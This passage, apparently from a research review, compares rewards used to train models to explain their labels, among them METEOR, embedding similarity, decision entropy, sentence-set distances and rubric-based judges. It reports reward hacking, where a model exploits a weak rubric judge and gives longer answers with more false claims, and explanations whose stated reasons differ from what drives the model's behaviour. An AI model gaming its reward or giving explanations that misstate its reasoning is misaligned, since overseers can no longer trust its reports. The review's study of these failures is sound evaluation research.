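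$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right),$$

where each $G$ is the average score in that group. Giving the groups equal weight keeps leaking explanations from dominating the result, but it can give a small group a lot of influence. About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label by this measure, so the other 3% determine half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can undermine the adjustment.

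Two of Hase and colleagues' models had almost the same BLEU score on e-SNLI, 19.5 and 19.4, but their LAS scores were −15.8 and 4.3 percentage points. The first model generated its explanations without access to its labels, and they made those labels harder to predict. The second generated its explanations with the labels available. Hase and colleagues conclude that BLEU does not correlate with LAS, but they compared only a few models, and the one with the highest BLEU score also had the highest LAS score on both of their datasets. The near tie is clearer evidence that models with similar BLEU scores can differ greatly in simulatability.

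Human ratings would not have solved this, because even a reward that matched them perfectly would be a weak measure of faithfulness. In Hase and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' ratings had little relationship with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label.

#### Predictions about similar inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask the observer about a different input. For example, the observer sees a model's diagnosis for one heart patient and predicts its diagnosis for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

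$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour. But 5% to 15% of each model's explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

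Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements were nearly as useful, with NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. This is mildly encouraging for METEOR because it suggests that a reference written by another model may describe much of what the trained model relies on. However, the models probably used similar evidence for simple questions about patients, employees and incomes. A fine-tuned meme classifier may have learned shortcuts that GPT-4o did not use when it wrote the references, and METEOR could not reveal them.

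The Hateful Memes dataset would suit this test because it includes harmless versions of some hateful memes. An observer could read a model's explanation for the hateful version and predict the model's label for the harmless one. Running the test on models trained with and without the METEOR reward would show whether the reward affects how faithful the explanations are.

### When a good justification is enough

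A moderator may not need to know how the model reached its label. If the explanation is that the tomato post offers readers a discount, the moderator can check the post, compare it with the forum's rules and decide whether to remove it. The discount is a valid reason for removal, and the moderator can give it as the forum's own, even if the model's label depended on the exclamation mark.

For this purpose, an explanation's closeness to a good reference is some evidence of its quality, because the reference gives a reason that supports the correct label and a similar explanation is more likely to give that reason. METEOR's low correlations with human ratings show that this evidence is weak for a single explanation, and it becomes weaker once a model has learned to raise its METEOR score. The evidence also depends on the label being right. New posts have no gold label to check against, and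 a persuasive justification for a wrong label could make a moderator less likely to notice the mistake.

A justification is not enough to predict what the model will do next. A developer who reads only sound reasons about discounts will not learn that the model also removes harmless posts with exclamation marks. The tomato grower might read the explanation, delete the brand name and the discount but keep the exclamation mark, and have the post taken down again.

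## Other rewards for explanations

METEOR is a crude reward even when the reader only needs a good justification. BERTScore and PrefBERT, the rewards tried on long answers, were meant to compare meaning instead of words. Four other experiments from 2025 and 2026 used GRPO with rewards based on embeddings, the model's confidence in the right label, matching sentences, and a language model's judgement against written criteria. Only one of the four had people judge the trained model's explanations.

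### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used embeddings to reward explanations of answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Their references were explanations by tutors. A small network with 600 million parameters turned each explanation into one vector, and the reward was

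$$R = 4\left[\cos(g, t) - \cos(g, m)\right],$$

where $g$ is the vector of the generated explanation, $t$ that of the reference, and $m$ the average vector of randomly chosen texts from the dataset. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.

The reward includes the second term because all explanations of exam questions resemble each other, so their cosines are generally high. Suppose a specific explanation has a cosine of 0.90 with its reference and 0.75 with the average, while a stock explanation has 0.82 and 0.80. Their similarities to the reference differ by only 0.08, but their rewards are 0.60 and 0.08. METEOR does not correct for stock wording in this way.

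The total reward also included 1 point each for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section. In other runs, Pappone and colleagues replaced the similarity reward with ROUGE-L or with a language model's rating, or added ROUGE-L to it. Three language models then compared pairs of explanations without being told which system wrote each one, and their choices determined each system's Elo rating, as in chess.

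| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1466.8 |
| Further pretraining on textbooks | 1503.8 |
| Further pretraining, then SFT | 1484.7 |
| GRPO, language model's rating | 1480.6 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| GRPO, similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO, similarity | 1554.4 |

Under the usual Elo formula, the similarity model's 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L model means the judges would prefer its explanation about 57% of the time. Its lead over the version with both rewards corresponds to 52%, which is too small to show that adding ROUGE-L does harm.

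This is one of the few experiments that compare an overlap metric with an alternative while keeping the reward for a correct answer the same. ROUGE-L did no visible harm, and the model trained with it rated 22 points above the SFT model, a win rate of about 53%. The choice of explanation reward made almost no difference to accuracy on a set of questions in logic, mathematics and physics, which was 58.1% with the similarity reward and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or the language model's rating.

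The abstract of *Shaping Explanations* says that the similarity reward improved faithfulness, but the judges compared the explanations on soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, none of which depends on how the model reached its answer. There were no human judges.

Pappone and colleagues warn that a model could still game their reward in unforeseen ways. One possibility is that a model could outscore an exact copy of the reference. If the reference has a cosine of 0.80 with the average, a copy of it scores 4 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.80, while a text with a cosine of 0.85 with the reference and 0.60 with the average scores 1.00. A model could therefore gain by sounding less like an explanation, perhaps by listing the technical terms that set the question apart. Whether any readable text reaches such values depends on the encoder, and the published results do not show that a model gamed the reward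 this way.

Negation is another possible weakness. "The post offers a discount, so it is an advert" and "The post offers a discount, but it is not an advert" share a topic and most of their words, so an encoder may place them close together. METEOR has the same problem. A developer could measure the effect for a given encoder by scoring some references against their negations.

### Confidence in the right label

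Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, train models to explain hateful memes without rewarding resemblance to any reference. Their reward rests on the idea that a good explanation leads to a sharp and correct decision. The model writes the explanation first and the label second, and Conditional Decision Entropy (CDE) measures how unsure it is of the label once the explanation is written:

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} \pi(d \mid e, x)\,\log \pi(d \mid e, x).$$

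Here $x$ is the meme, $e$ the explanation, $d$ a possible label and $\pi$ the probability the model assigns to $d$. CDE is zero when the model assigns one label a probability of 1. With two labels and natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.69, when both labels are equally likely.

Mei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for the right label, 1 for the right format, and up to 0.2 for this measure. The table shows the CDE reward at three levels of confidence.

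| Probability of the likelier label | CDE | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 91% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |

The reward does not change with confidence when CDE is below 0.1 or above 0.5. As a result, once every output in a GRPO group has the right label and at least about 98% confidence, all of them earn 0.20 and the reward cancels out, whereas their METEOR scores would still differ.

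#### Results on three sets of memes

The comparison model was trained with plain GRPO, using only the label and format rewards. The benchmarks were Hateful Memes, MAMI (memes about women) and PrideMM (memes about LGBTQ+ people). The table shows a seven-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 for deciding whether a meme is hateful.

| Benchmark | SFT on labels, no explanation | Plain GRPO | ExPO-HM | CDE, plain GRPO | CDE, ExPO-HM |
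|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 75.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| MAMI | 78.1 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| PrideMM | 75.6 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Plain GRPO did slightly worse than a model that gave labels without explanations, and ExPO-HM did better than both on all three benchmarks. But ExPO-HM also changes the earlier training. Its SFT stage puts a moderation manual in the prompt, and its GRPO stage starts with detailed categories, such as the kind of attack, before moving to whether a meme is hateful. On Hateful Memes, Mei and colleagues added these two changes and the new reward one at a time. A language model scored how well the explanations agreed with human-written ones, on a scale that they treat as running from 0 to 10.

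| Training | Macro-F1 | Explanation score | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With the manual | 75.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| And detailed categories first | 78.4 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| And the CDE reward | 81.1 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The CDE reward accounts for 2.7 of the 6.6 points gained in macro-F1 and 0.4 of the 1.0 point gained in explanation score. Most of the fall in CDE came before the model received any reward for it.

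Three human annotators per example also rated how well each explanation helps someone understand why a meme is hateful or harmless. On a scale from 0 to 4, plain GRPO averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM averaged 2.2. This is the best evidence from any of the four experiments that training improved explanations for readers, although 2.2 is close to the middle of the scale. The annotators compared only the full system with plain GRPO, so their ratings do not show how much the CDE reward contributed.

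Human-written reference explanations helped little in this experiment. SFT on them left the explanation score at 5.0, the same as before training. After GRPO with the CDE reward, the model that started from human explanations scored 5.7, and the one that started from the manual scored 6.2.

#### Right label, wrong explanation

A wrong explanation can earn the full CDE reward if the label is right, although a confident wrong label incurs a penalty of 0.05. For the tomato post, either "This is obviously an advert" or an invented claim that the writer owns a shop would leave the model almost certain that the label should be "advert". Each would earn 0.20, as much as an accurate sentence about the discount.

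The formula also leaves out the model's confidence before the explanation. If the post alone makes a model 99% sure, any explanation that does not lower this confidence earns the full amount. Simulatability tests avoid part of this problem because they include a prediction without the explanation.

There is no sign that the model merely restated the label. Putting the detailed categories first raised the average output from 28 tokens to 52, and the annotators found ExPO-HM's explanations more helpful than plain GRPO's. They also judged that ExPO-HM's explanations supported the label in 100% of cases, compared with 96% for plain GRPO, but a restatement of the label would pass that test too.

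Mei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between CDE and the explanation score as evidence that CDE tracks quality. They calculated it from 60 averages, one for each of three runs of 20 set-ups. As with METEOR, a strong correlation across averages may not hold for the individual texts that GRPO rewards.

A further drawback is that moderators could not use ExPO-HM's confidence to find its mistakes. On the validation memes, its average CDE was 0.019 when the label was right and 0.048 when it was wrong, so it was nearly certain in most of its mistakes. Plain GRPO was much less confident when wrong, with an average CDE of 0.226. Measures that compare confidence with accuracy still improved overall with ExPO-HM, partly because it made fewer mistakes.

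CDE could not reward the explanations from Kmainasi and colleagues' meme models, because these models generate the label before the explanation. It could reward only the private reasoning that comes before the label.

### Matching sentences in X-ray reports

A radiology report lists separate observations, and their order carries little meaning. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, therefore compare reports sentence by sentence. They turn every sentence into an embedding and measure the distance $d$ between two sentences as half of one minus their cosine. If $A$ holds the $n$ generated sentences and $B$ the $m$ reference sentences, the Chamfer distance is

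$$D_{\text{Chamfer}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B} d(a,b) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A} d(a,b)\right).$$

The first average is high when the report has sentences that match nothing in the reference, and the second is high when the report omits something in the reference. They correspond to precision and recall and have equal weight, whereas METEOR gives recall far more weight than precision. The Hausdorff distance replaces both averages with the distance of the worst-matched sentence on either side. The reward is the sum of one minus the distance for each of the two parts of a report, the Findings (the observations) and the Impression (their summary).

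Gulluk and colleagues trained three models on two collections of chest X-rays. They compared SFT with four GRPO rewards: format alone, format with an exact match to the reference, and format with either distance. They did not use METEOR, BLEU or ROUGE as a reward, but reported all three as test scores, along with two clinical measures. RadGraph F1 compares the medical terms and relations that a program extracts from the generated and reference reports. CheXbert F1, a macro-F1, compares which conditions on a fixed list each report mentions or rules out.

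The next table shows which reward came first on each measure.

| Part of report, dataset | Model | METEOR | RadGraph | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, ReXGradient | Qwen3-VL-2B | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
| Findings, ReXGradient | Qwen3-VL-4B | Chamfer | Chamfer | Chamfer |
| Findings, ReXGradient | Gemma3-4B | exact match | Chamfer | Chamfer |
| Findings, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen3-VL-2B | Hausdorff | Hausdorff | Hausdorff |
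| Findings, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen3-VL-4B | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
| Findings, MIMIC-CXR | Gemma3-4B | Chamfer | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
| Impression, ReXGradient | Qwen3-VL-2B | Hausdorff | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
| Impression, ReXGradient | Qwen3-VL-4B | Chamfer | Chamfer | Chamfer |
| Impression, ReXGradient | Gemma3-4B | exact match | exact match | Chamfer |

The reward with the best METEOR score also had the best RadGraph score in six of the nine rows and the best CheXbert score in five. It had the best score on both in only three. Some of the disagreements are near ties. With Gemma3-4B on the ReXGradient Findings, exact match scored higher than Chamfer on METEOR (0.340 to 0.338) but lower on RadGraph (0.255 to 0.257). Other disagreements are larger. With Qwen3-VL-2B on the same Findings, the Chamfer reward raised METEOR from 0.324 after SFT to 0.356. The two clinical measures moved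 in opposite directions, with RadGraph falling from 0.247 to 0.224 and CheXbert rising from 0.705 to 0.734.

Averaged over the three models, one reward does win on all three measures for the Findings: Chamfer on ReXGradient and Hausdorff on MIMIC-CXR.

The clearest conflict is in the MIMIC-CXR Impressions, where the exact-match reward had the highest BLEU-4 and RadGraph scores but the lowest CheXbert score for all three models. Its average CheXbert score was 0.566, compared with 0.606 after SFT and 0.641 with the Hausdorff reward. This may be because exact matches are easiest for healthy patients, whose reports often end with a stock sentence such as "No active disease". A model that learned to write that sentence more often would match many references word for word but miss rare conditions. Gulluk and colleagues do not break down the results in a way that would test this.

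No radiologist judged the reports, so we don't know which measure was right when the measures disagreed. But for those Impressions, a developer who chose the reward with the highest word overlap would have chosen the one that did worst on conditions.

Repeating a sentence can raise the Chamfer reward, because several generated sentences can match the same reference sentence. Suppose a report has two good sentences, each at a distance of 0.05 from the reference, and a bad one at 0.35. The first average is 0.15. If the model repeats one of the good sentences three more times, the average falls to 0.10 and the reward rises by 0.025, although the report contains nothing new. This repetition would not raise the METEOR score. It would not change the Hausdorff distance either, but that distance depends only on the worst sentence.

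When a label's explanation and its reference are each one sentence long, both distances reduce to the ordinary cosine distance. Matching by sentence could help only with longer explanations, such as the 87-word references for Hateful Memes.

### Judges with written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer. A language model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

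$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

A rubric for the tomato post might give 2 points for identifying both the named product and the discount, and 1 point for contrasting the post with gardening advice. Unlike METEOR, it would accept any wording, but the reward would depend on how the judge interprets the rubric. If an explanation mentioned only the product, a strict judge would give it 0 out of 3 and a lenient one would give it 2.

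In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such judgements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and much more expensive to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

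#### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the panel unanimously rejected 39 of 100 equally weighted criteria, the rate would be 39%.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical / science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science | Change in overall quality, medical / science |
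|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | −2.26 / −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21% | 19–28% | −0.95 / −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger judge, the two stayed close, and the judge's exploitation rate showed no upward trend.

The rate reflects more than exploitation. A careless judge would credit some unmet criteria even if the model had learned nothing about its habits, so the 39% at the start is partly judge error. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, making mistakes a larger share of the new credits. The gap between the training reward and the panel's score is therefore better evidence of exploitation. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, also suggest exploitation.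 The model trained with the weaker judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, like the tomato explanation that mentions the product but not the discount. In another 21.1%, the credited answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion.

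#### Rubrics that leave things out

The problem remained even with an accurate judge, because the rubrics were incomplete. For the run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training on the medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

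Ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The same kind of rating for overall quality (last column of the table above) fell in all four runs, though by much less with the stronger judge.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors it should avoid or claims that the judge had to verify. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. METEOR's emphasis on recall creates a similar imbalance. Using a rubric instead removes the dependence on exact words but can still reward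 the model for saying more.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between this imbalance and the loss of quality a correlation, and they did not train on rubrics with more penalties. Their evidence that quality fell also comes entirely from language models. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other, but that does not show that people would also prefer the shorter answers overall, and patients might prefer the complete ones.

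Later work tries to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to detect when a model begins to exploit them.

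The criteria for short explanations of labels could be simple and include penalties, such as one for naming a reason that is not in the post. But scoring would still be expensive, because each of the roughly 680,000 explanations in the meme experiments would require a call to a large language model. A rubric also would not show whether the model based its label on the stated reason, unless the judge was given causal attributions like those of Ferreira and colleagues.

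### The rewards side by side

In the table, "calculated" marks exploits that follow from a reward's formula but that the experiments did not test for.

| Reward | What it needs | Cost per explanation | Known exploit | Did people judge the trained model's texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | reference explanation | word matching, no neural network | common words strung together, seen in the stories | no |
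| Embedding similarity (Pappone and colleagues) | reference explanation | one pass through a small encoder | text less typical of explanations than the reference itself (calculated) | no, three language models did |
| Conditional Decision Entropy (Mei and colleagues) | gold label, and an explanation written before the label | almost none, since it uses the model's own label probabilities | restating the right label or inventing a reason for it (calculated) | yes, three annotators per example |
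| Set distance (Gulluk and colleagues) | reference report | one small encoder pass per sentence | repeating a well-matched sentence, for Chamfer only (calculated) | no, automatic measures only |
| Rubric and judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | weighted criteria for each prompt | one call to a large language model | half-met criteria and longer answers with more false claims, both measured | no, three language models did |
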